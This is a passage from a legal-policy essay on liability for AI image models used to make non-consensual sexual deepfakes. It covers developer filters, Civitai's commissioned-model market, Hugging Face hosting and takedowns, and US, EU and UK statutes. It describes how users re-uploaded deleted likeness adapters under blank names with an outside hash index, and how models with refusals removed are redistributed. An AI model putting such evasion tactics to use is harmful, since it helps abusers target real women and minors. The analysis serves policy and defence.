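Under Grokster, a missing filter does not prove inducement without other evidence of intent. Removing a working filter is more revealing than never having built one, because it shows that the company knew how to limit the danger and had seen the effect on users. In a negligence case, the removal is strong evidence that the precaution was feasible and that the company understood the risk.

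Training data choices are not conclusive evidence of a developer's purpose. A developer that restores nudity to its training data after thousands of users complain may want to win back painters, adult studios and people who resent being told what they can draw. Those are lawful customers, and in Hikma the Supreme Court readily accepted an ordinary commercial explanation. Wanting to attract more users would not be enough to prove an intent to induce misuse either, since Grokster treated the companies' advertising income only as support for stronger evidence.

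The answer changes if the company specifically wanted the abusive customers. A manager might write that nudify apps were switching to a competitor and that the next version had to win them back. The company might then remove the filter and send those apps early copies. Removing the filter would be one of several steps aimed at people the company knew were abusing others, much as StreamCast pursued Napster's users. The company would not need to advertise publicly for this to count as inducement.

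The Reddit comments that Kamachee and colleagues quote do not establish this. They mention celebrities and artists as well as sexual content, and none asks for help in abusing a real person. They are also complaints from users, not statements by the developer. Stability AI staff's written reactions to such complaints would be much better evidence, if the case continues long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them. IPWatchdog reports that the judge in the artists' case against Stability AI thought the meaning of the chief executive's remarks could be resolved only at that stage.

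If courts give too much weight to a rollback, cautious lawyers might advise developers not to try a filter at all, since loosening it later would create evidence against them. Courts can reduce this problem by treating a developer that never filtered the same way in negligence as one that loosened its filter. Once one developer has shown that a filter works without undue burden, another that never tries it may be just as careless as one that gives it up. A developer should also be free to correct a filter that removes too much, if it records its reasons and tests the result.

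### Is caution pointless once other models are out?

Developers can object that filtering achieves nothing when anyone can download an unfiltered model from someone else. The history of Stable Diffusion 2.x partly supports this objection. Users who disliked 2.x kept using the first version or later moved to SDXL, and people made many sexual derivatives of both. Filtering one model in the middle of the series may have done little to reduce the total amount of abuse.

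But the objection succeeds completely only if everyone who wants to make an abusive image is willing to switch models. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new image model to make a fake nude of someone they know. The developer filters it, and 6,000 of them use an older model while 1,500 find a fine-tuned copy of the new one. The other 2,500 give up, so the filter prevents 2,500 fakes even though most people get around it. Nobody has measured the real proportion who give up.

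Kamachee and colleagues expect developers' choices about training data and safeguards to reduce misuse substantially, because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison supports the idea that small obstacles discourage casual users. But search engines are more like model hosts than developers, and someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version to buy instead.

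Stability AI cannot fairly excuse the release of SDXL by pointing to unfiltered alternatives, because the main one in July 2023 was its own earlier model. A better model can also increase abuse even when a worse one is already free, and SDXL was not a mere duplicate. By the plaintiffs' account, it revived a market of users whom the filter had disappointed, and the same searches on Civitai now return more sexual images for SDXL than for the first generation.

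The argument that the perpetrator could have used another model is no defense to a claim of inducement, just as someone who encourages fraud is not excused because the fraudster could have found encouragement elsewhere. In negligence, it is a serious argument about causation, because the defendant can say that the perpetrator would have made the same picture anyway. A court would have to decide that from evidence about the particular person. A stepfather who picked the least restrictive service he could find might have kept looking if that one had been unavailable, while a 15-year-old who used the first app in a search result might not have.

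Early releases deserve the most care because later corrections reach few of their users. LAION published a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset in August 2024, but developers had already trained models on the original, and people still use those models. Similarly, the first developer to release a video model clearly better than Wan will have more influence over abuse than a developer who matches that model much later.

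## What hosting platforms do beyond storing files

A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, but a host can stop supplying new copies. Many hosts do more than supply copies. By 2024, Civitai ranked image models, sold a virtual currency, let users pay one another to make new models, and ran machines that trained adapters and generated pictures. Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's count of 446,000 adapters trained on the site that year. Whether such a host is still a neutral supplier depends on which of its services the abuser used.

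### Eight services, from storage to image generation

The table orders a host's services by how much each contributes to the finished image or text.

| Service | What the host adds | What the host can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Disk space and a download link | Whatever the uploader wrote |
| Indexing | Search, tags and categories | Which words people search for |
| Recommending | A prominent position | Which files are popular |
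| Converting | A smaller copy that runs on cheaper hardware | The file's name, description and origin |
| Paying creators | Money that rises with downloads or use | Which files earn the most |
| Running paid requests | A market where buyers commission new files | What a buyer wants before anyone makes it |
| Training adapters | The computing that produces a new file | The training pictures and captions |
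| Generating images | The computing that produces the picture | The prompt, any uploaded photograph and the result |

The order is approximate. Running an automatic conversion tool takes more computing than publishing a list of recommended models, but an employee who picks models for that list has probably looked at them.

A host's role changes most when it takes paid requests. A host that runs commissions, trains adapters or generates images receives the customer's request before the work is done and can refuse it, whereas one that stores, lists or converts a file, or pays its maker, is dealing with something that already exists. If a customer uploads 20 photographs of a neighbour and orders an adapter, the host has the photographs before the adapter exists and could ask whether she agreed.

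A platform that runs models for its users also faces pressure that a person with a downloaded file can ignore. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the company was withdrawing Stability AI's main models from its image generator because the developer had banned sexually explicit uses from 31 July. Computing suppliers can apply this pressure too. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML, which provided computing for Civitai's generator, ended the relationship after 404 Media investigated what users were making.

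### Civitai's market for commissioned models

Civitai calls its paid requests "bounties". A customer describes the model or picture they want, adds example images and offers a reward in the site's currency, which costs a dollar per thousand units. Other users submit entries, and the customer rewards one or more of them.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 public requests from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025 for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. About 62% were for adapters and 30% for images, and 84% ended in an award. Nearly half were for explicit material, a category that includes some graphic violence, and by September 2024 explicit requests made up more than half of each week's total. Rewards averaged about $6 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the rest, although some customers also paid people outside the official system.

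The researchers used an AI model to find requests for deepfakes and checked its results by hand. They confirmed 323, or 6.7% of the total, of which 289 (90%) were for depictions of women. Actresses were the most common subjects. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, but this may be an undercount because the AI model refused to process very explicit pictures. The researchers searched those requests by their text alone, and would have missed a real person who appeared only in an example image. A customer could also order an ordinary-looking adapter of an actress and later use it to make nudes, though many of the people who posted the other 299 requests may have wanted only what they asked for.

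Civitai displayed a notice on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake requests and 58% of the explicit ones. The notice limited people to non-commercial use and images suitable for work, and offered the person depicted a way to have the request removed. The study could not establish whether software or the customers triggered it. Either way, Civitai's system had recorded that 14 of the 24 explicit requests involved a real person. That is much more specific than knowing that some users make deepfakes, though it does not prove that an employee read any of the 14.

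In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people. Such requests, both explicit and non-explicit, were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results. The researchers do not report how many were posted after the ban, so some may predate it.

In four cases the customer claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One made the claim only after other users questioned his request, saying that the woman in the examples was his wife. Civitai had no way for her to confirm this. A host that arranges commissions is well placed to ask for confirmation because it has an account for the customer and can withhold the reward.

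People can still commission models after one market closes. Wang and colleagues traced a campaign that used 668 models on three platforms to advertise a custom model-making service, which had completed 914 commissions. A host that carries such advertisements is much less involved in the commissions than Civitai was in its bounties, because the buyer and maker agree on terms elsewhere.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

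Civitai first tried to restrict content showing real people without banning it. In spring 2025 it stopped creators from earning money from this content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These measures did not satisfy its payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

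On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, "regardless of context or rating". Its *Policy Update* (2025) explained that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban covered celebrities and private individuals, including fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return.

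The ban removed much lawful material along with the abusive material. An adapter a satirist made to depict a president and one a performer made to depict herself both broke the new rule. A payment company has little reason to care about losing such material, since it gains almost nothing from political parody and risks embarrassment from deepfakes. But the rule was easy to apply, because moderators no longer had to guess what an uploader intended.

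Other hosts faced the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models soon afterwards. Payment companies can put this pressure only on hosts that sell something, because volunteers who put free files on somebody else's servers don't need card payments.

### Five thousand models under blank names

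Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them, and users organised on Discord to save as many as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred them in batches. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the copies the reporter found were at most a tenth of them.

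The uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find her adapter. A separate website had an index where visitors could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that identifies the file. The site then showed sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

Under this arrangement, Hugging Face held the weights, but the name and sample pictures that showed their purpose were on a site it did not run, so a moderator looking at the bare page would have seen nothing to object to. Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made without consent, but they did not explicitly ban models of real people, such as the two re-uploaded models that depicted Vladimir Putin.

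Once reporters had described the disguise, Hugging Face could no longer credibly claim not to know about it. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company said its team was always looking for content that broke its rules, and invited Transformer to report any it found. Kamachee and colleagues cite evidence that some of the models stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that by June 2026, most of the users Transformer had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

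Hugging Face could easily have found the copies by comparing hashes. The researchers who studied Civitai had a list of the deleted models' hashes, which Hugging Face could have checked against its own files. This method catches only exact copies, because changing a single number in a file changes its hash. But the archivists had an incentive to leave the files unaltered, since their own index relied on the same hashes.

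### What takedowns achieve

A file removed from one site often reappears on another. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models in their study were still available through an archive site after their original hosts had banned them. The archive publishes no content rules and mostly links to files stored elsewhere. A mass migration to the archive followed on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. The 12% includes lawful adult material, so it doesn't measure how much abuse continues.

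*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what users did after the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes. The site closed in May 2025 when a service provider cut it off, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing such images. The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks. They combined activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how its deepfake section would have developed without the two events. Deepfake posts and requests rose above these estimates, and on some sites so did the number of new contributors.

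This is good evidence that people moved, but it does not show that the shutdown failed. If a closed site had 1,000 users, of whom 600 moved to its competitors and 400 gave up, activity on the competitors would rise while the total fell. Activity on one of the three sites had started rising before the shutdown. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one event.

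Takedowns look promising for language models with their refusals removed because redistribution is concentrated in a few accounts. 10a Labs traced just over half of the repackaged copies to three accounts, and calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. Removing a large redistributor takes down hundreds or thousands of files at once, while removing an original does little because other people's copies remain. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data.

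The gain may not last, because the original models would still be online and at least 1,011 accounts repackage such models, so another account could convert them again with automated software. The largest redistributor works from public requests, which its users could make elsewhere. A host would also be removing general-purpose tools that novelists and security testers use, which is harder to justify than removing a model built to undress people.

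Easy installation may matter more than the number of files. Among the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention the Ollama program in their instructions, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025 as Ollama's catalogue matured, several months before the surge in new models with refusals removed. Other things were changing too, so the timing doesn't prove that the catalogue caused the growth, but it suggests that removing an abusive model from a popular catalogue could reduce its use even if the file remained available somewhere obscure.

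### Undressing tools on Hugging Face's own machines

Hugging Face also hosts small applications called Spaces, which let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading anything. Someone else writes the application, but Hugging Face can supply the computer that runs it. When it does so for an image model, its role is much closer to generating images than to storing files.

The European research group AI Forensics ran three tests of these applications in the summer of 2026. In one, reported in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the group collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for prohibited content, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The test could detect only safeguards in the application's code,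 so it would miss any safeguards the developer had trained into the model itself, such as refusing to undress someone.

The researchers therefore tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They used an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one short, direct request to make her topless. Seven of the nine models complied.

For the last test, the group published its own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. Every visitor received an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked part of its work. About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or roughly 50, involved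 a minor. Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because their Spaces were not marketed for sexual content, but the true share may be lower. Visitors who received an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and people whose requests fail elsewhere may try every new Space they see. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. Even so, roughly six in ten requests sought to undress or sexualise somebody on pages that offered ordinary photo editing, so a host that knows this can no longer treat such misuse as rare.

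WIRED reported Hugging Face's reply, and Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cited that reporting in a letter to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards for image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, and how a victim could report a tool. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

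Hugging Face's technical objection has some merit. Each Space runs its author's own code, and a prompt may pass through it in a form that a general filter can't recognise. But the company can test an application without reading anyone's prompts. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) with a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce intimate images. Such a test detects ability rather than purpose, so it would also flag general editing tools whose authors never considered nudity. Hugging Face could require a filter for those tools instead of deleting them.

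### Section 230 and helping to create content

In the United States, a host's main protection against claims over other people's content is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection can apply even if the host knew about the material and left it up. It does not apply to federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, so it would not stop a federal prosecution over child sexual abuse material.

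The protection ends where the host is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court considered a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched them on their answers. The court held that a site loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The compulsory questions did that, but an empty box for further comments did not, even though some users filled it with discriminatory remarks.

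An appeals court applied similar reasoning to paid requests in FTC v. Accusearch (2009). Accusearch sold private telephone records through its website. It passed customers' orders to outside researchers, who obtained the records, usually by fraud or theft. The court found the company responsible for developing the content because it had solicited requests for confidential information and paid researchers to find it.

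A market for commissioned deepfakes looks similar to Accusearch's business, but how similar depends on how the host runs it. Almost everything customers ordered from Accusearch was confidential by law, whereas most Civitai requests did not involve real people. Accusearch also took the orders and paid the researchers itself. A host that offered a menu with "nude" and "upload her photo" as options would be much closer to both Accusearch and Roommates.com than a host that offered a blank request form.

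The law on recommendations is less settled. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), one federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. Another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's algorithm in M.P. v. Meta the following year. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in Gonzalez v. Google (2023) but ruled on other grounds. A host that automatically lists an abusive adapter as "trending" might therefore have a defence in one state and not in another.

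Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims over a person's likeness. In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), a television newsreader sued after an advertisement used her photograph without permission. The appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Facebook, because the law has an exception for intellectual property claims and her right to control commercial use of her likeness counted as intellectual property. The appeals court that covers California limits that exception to federal intellectual property law. An actress could use the Hepp ruling against a host that profits from an adapter that reproduces her face, but a schoolgirl might struggle to show that her likeness has the commercial value such claims often require.

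### Copyright notices

To be protected from copyright damages under the DMCA's notice system, a host must respond to complaints, act promptly if it learns of specific infringement in some other way, and not profit directly from infringement it can control. If an uploader objects to a removal, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues. The statute does not require hosts to search for infringement.

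The system works less well for an adapter than for a copied film. A photographer might complain that someone trained an adapter on her pictures, but the file contains numbers, and courts disagree about whether those can amount to a copy. In November 2025 an English judge held, in Getty's case against Stability AI, that a model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. An adapter trained on 20 pictures of one person is more likely to have memorised them than a model trained on billions of pictures, but someone would have to prove that for the particular file.

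This protection also covers only material that a host stores at a user's direction. A picture the host's own image generator has just produced does not easily fit that description.

### The European test of an active role

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which carried over a rule from 2000, protects hosts from liability for illegal content that users store, provided the hosts don't know about it and act quickly once they do. A sufficiently precise complaint counts as knowledge. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, and hosts don't lose protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content.

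A host can rely on this exemption only if its role is neutral. In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), a case about counterfeit and unauthorised cosmetics sold on eBay, the CJEU held that eBay would lose the exemption for any offers it had helped sellers promote or present more effectively, because that help would make its role active. Even a neutral marketplace loses the exemption if it knows facts that would have made a careful business realise the offer was illegal.

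The CJEU explained the limit further in YouTube and Cyando (2021). YouTube automatically indexed videos, offered a search function and recommended videos to users. These features alone did not give it knowledge of particular illegal uploads, so it did not lose the exemption by offering them. Under the ruling, a service takes part in copyright infringement if it helps select the illegal material, provides tools specifically intended for illegal sharing or knowingly promotes such sharing. A business model that encourages illegal uploads can be evidence of knowing promotion.

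Like the arrangement for Civitai's deleted models, Cyando's service stored files but had no search function, and outsiders published collections of links to them. Cyando also paid uploaders according to how often people downloaded their files. The CJEU left the German courts to decide whether the business as a whole relied on infringement. A host that only stores re-uploaded adapters and pays nobody has a better defence than Cyando, but the lack of a search function does not by itself make a host innocent.

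Data protection law may require more. In Russmedia (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The CJEU held that the marketplace should have identified advertisements containing such sensitive information before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had her consent. It also held that the hosting exemption did not relieve the marketplace of these duties.

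The Russmedia ruling could apply to likeness adapters. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice contains personal data, and the same seems true of an adapter that reproduces a particular person's face. Under the ruling's reasoning, a host might have to check that a named woman consented before it publishes an adapter that reproduces her likeness and is labelled for pornography. The case concerned a marketplace that reserved broad rights to use its customers' advertisements, so a host with narrower terms could argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

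### What no court has decided about model files

These rules developed around posts, videos and goods for sale. Courts have yet to settle how they apply to weights, including whether an adapter can be illegal content when it contains no picture and does nothing until someone runs it. A host might accept that a fake nude is illegal but deny that the adapter used to make it is illegal.

Courts have also not decided who creates an adapter that a host's machines train from a customer's photographs. The customer chose the pictures, but the host's software calculated every number in the file. The host's position is weaker still for generated images. During the Gonzalez argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes text goes beyond selecting or organising what others have said and might not be protected by Section 230, though his remark was not a ruling.

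No court has decided how far a complaint about one file extends to other versions of it. In a 2019 case about defamatory posts on Facebook, the CJEU allowed national courts to order the removal of identical and equivalent posts, provided the host did not have to make its own judgment about each one. A compressed copy of an abusive adapter has different weights and a different hash but does the same thing. Whether it counts as equivalent may depend on how reliably software can match it to the original.

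### Should hosts search for abusive models themselves?

Hosts can find many abusive models without sophisticated technology, because makers who want an audience have to describe what they offer. Wang and colleagues found the restricted models in their study using only keyword searches and an AI model, and a host could do the same with better access to its own data. Waiting for complaints also leaves victims to find the models, and they may not know that an adapter made to depict them exists, particularly if its page doesn't name them.

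The usual objection to screening is scale, because more files mean more mistakes. Suppose a host has a million files, 1,000 of them abusive, and a screening tool that catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The tool would flag 39,960 non-abusive files, so about 98% of its warnings would be wrong. Deleting every flagged file would be indefensible. Having people review the flagged files would be slow, but they would have about 41,000 files to check instead of a million.

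Keywords alone are poor evidence of what a model is for. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results, but several of the terms are everyday words, and the paper warns that a match does not prove a model's purpose. Wang and colleagues found that some makers deliberately add prohibited terms to harmless descriptions so that other sites' filters will block people from re-uploading stolen copies of their work. Others disguise the terms to get past the same filters.

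Broad discretion to remove models can also suppress lawful speech. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports on models that imitated the two presidents' voices. Whatever the reason for treating them differently, a host that judges political parody case by case encourages governments to ask for special treatment. Hugging Face's decisions about language models modified to remove their refusals also look uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in October 2026 the company took down one that its maker had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks but left others with similar descriptions online. The company did not explain the difference. Uploaders whose files are removed and victims whose complaints are rejected both need a reason and a way to appeal.

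Some hosts have asked uploaders to help prevent misuse. After warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to produce CSAM or material promoting terrorism. eSafety expects the company to enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. The terms may help with careful developers, but someone who uploads an undressing model anonymously is unlikely to comply.

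The objection about scale is weakest for the files and applications that a host itself promotes. Hugging Face's staff cannot test all of its roughly 1.5 million Spaces, but AI Forensics needed only one prompt for each of the nine models behind the site's top-ranked image editors. A host could run the same check before putting an application at the top of a list. It could also check each commission before accepting payment, since refusing the request then would prevent the model from being made on its site.

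## Statutes that ban or regulate abuse tools directly

Several legislatures have banned the supply of abuse tools directly, as Congress did with drug pipes. Most of these laws concern tools that make sexual images. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a shift in American states from penalising people who make or share fake images to restricting the tools and platforms they use.

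| Law | Status in December 2026 | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | In force | Publishing intimate images; failing to remove them on request | Knowing publication | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor |
| California AB 621 | In force | Running a deepfake pornography service, or helping one | Knowledge or recklessness, sometimes presumed | $250,000 in statutory damages, plus punitive damages |
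| Texas nudification law | In force | Owning a nudification app, or handling payments for its images | Knowledge or reckless disregard that consent is missing | Damages |
| Texas AI act | In force | Developing or distributing a system for CSAM or sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" | $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties |
| Minnesota nudification law | On hold since 2 October | Letting people access, download or use a tool to nudify; advertising one | None stated | $500,000 per access, download or use |
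| UK nudification offence | In force since 29 June | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | What a reasonable person would think the tool is for | Three years in prison |
| UK CSAM generator offence | Passed, but not in force in late August | The same acts, plus possession | Suppliers and possessors can prove they had no cause for suspicion | Five years in prison |
| EU AI Act amendment | Agreed in May, to apply from 2 December | Supplying or using a system for CSAM or NCII | Purpose, or a lack of reasonable safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

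### A duty to remove images but not models

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher meant it to. The Act does not make it a crime to build a tool for making such images, or to make an image and keep it private.

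The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty has applied since 19 May 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers public websites and apps that mainly provide "a forum for user-generated content", and those that regularly publish NCII as part of their business. Civitai appears to qualify because users post pictures in its public galleries. Whether Hugging Face qualifies is less certain because it mostly stores models and datasets, and the Act's examples are messages, videos, images, games and audio files, though the list is not exhaustive. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, advises in its *Reminder* that every site hosting user uploads should assume it is covered.

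Even on a covered site, the removal duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction", and a model file probably isn't one. If an adapter's page displays a fake nude of an actress, she can have the picture removed, but the site can keep hosting the adapter.

She could argue that the adapter is itself a depiction. The Act borrows its definition from an earlier statute, which relies on federal CSAM law. Under that law, a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That phrase plainly covers an ordinary photo file, which always opens as the same picture. But an adapter produces nothing without a base model and a prompt, and it can then contribute to many different pictures. A court would probably reject her argument unless the adapter could reproduce a particular nude image it had memorised.

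### Services with a "primary purpose"

California's AB 621, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, applies to undressing services and the businesses that keep them running. California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) defines a deepfake pornography service as one whose "primary purpose" is to create realistic sexual images of people digitally. The law treats the operator as having made and disclosed the images. It presumes that the operator knew the people shown had not consented, unless the operator can produce their written consent. An operator cannot use the fact that it told users not to undress anyone without permission as a defence.

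People who knowingly facilitate the abuse, or recklessly aid it, are liable too. Suppose a victim writes to a company that rents computers to an undressing site, with evidence of what the site does and what the company supplies. If the company is still supplying the site 30 days later, the law presumes that it is liable. California's law therefore requires much more of a supplier that has received a precise warning than copyright law required of Cox, which won its case despite receiving more than 163,000 copyright notices.

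The 30-day rule works for continuing services such as computing and payments, but not for a developer whose weights the site downloaded a year earlier, because that developer no longer provides a service it could withdraw. The law also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects, so some hosts may avoid liability.

The "primary purpose" test should protect a general-purpose image model, but the statute does not specify how to determine a service's purpose. When AI Forensics published ordinary-looking image editors, about 73% of the requests submitted to them were sexual. Those pages were photo editors if purpose means what the operator designed and offered, but close to deepfake pornography services if it means what most visitors wanted. The first reading fits the word better, though an operator who saw such figures and changed nothing would find it harder to rely on that reading.

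San Francisco's city attorney, who had already sued operators of undressing websites, sponsored California's AB 621. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

Texas has a similar law, but it defines a nudification application more narrowly, as one "primarily designed and marketed" to produce fake intimate images. Under section 1201, the older law on circumvention tools, either design or marketing is enough. Texas requires both, so an undressing app that was never advertised might fall outside the definition.

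The same Texas law gives AI developers a defence if prosecutors accuse them of producing or distributing sexual deepfakes. To use it, a developer must have banned such images in terms that users accept before getting access, and must have taken technical steps to prevent them. The law's examples of such steps include filtering training data and checking finished images. A developer of an open-weight model can filter its data and show its terms before a download, but it cannot check images made on other people's computers. Anyone who gets the file from a re-uploader may also never have seen the terms.

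### "Sole intent" in the Texas AI act

Texas also has a general AI act, in force since January 2026, that is much harder to violate. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. In the earlier hypothetical, 10% of the images people made with an undressing adapter were lawful. The adapter's maker could claim to have intended those lawful uses too, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. The same claim would help much less under a test based on a product's primary purpose or likely use.

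Another provision is close to a statutory ban on inducement. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit a crime or harm themselves or others. Unlike the act's rule on deepfakes, it is not limited to sexual images. It could apply to someone who builds a chatbot from a model whose refusals have been removed and sells it to fraudsters, but it would not apply to a programmer who publishes the same weights for novelists.

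The act also does not hold a defendant liable for another person's forbidden use of its system. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the developer 60 days to correct the problem. Victims therefore cannot sue under the act, even if they know who made an abusive adapter, though other Texas laws may allow it.

### Minnesota's ban without a mental element

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting people "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image. To nudify means to realistically show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. The law does not require knowledge or intent. It also has no exception for consent, so a service would break the law by letting adults nudify pictures of themselves.

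The word "download" could bring open-weight models within the ban. On a literal reading, a developer who publishes a general-purpose image editor that will remove clothes when asked is allowing people to download a program to nudify pictures, even if the developer designed the editor for advertising agencies.

The law exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. That should protect traditional photo-editing software, where the user has to construct the fake by hand, but it may not protect a model that generates one from a one-line request. Installing the model might take considerable skill, but the definition covers skill in shaping the picture, not in setting up the software.

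xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted by Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, calls the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech a state may prohibit. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

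A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not discuss whether the company's constitutional argument was likely to succeed. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues.

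Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal may decide what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can penalise it. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1959, when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. An image service that risks $500,000 for each mistake might likewise refuse to draw swimmers or breastfeeding mothers.

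The comparison is imperfect because Minnesota's penalties are civil, and xAI's model makes the picture while a bookseller only stocks what others wrote. But the law's lack of any defence for careful companies is a weakness. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. Even if that is true, a single failure would break Minnesota's law, and the company would be in the same legal position as one that had never built a filter.

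### Britain's offences of making and supplying

The nudification offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which should include an adapter or a full set of weights. Unlike Minnesota's law, the offence gives careful suppliers a defence.

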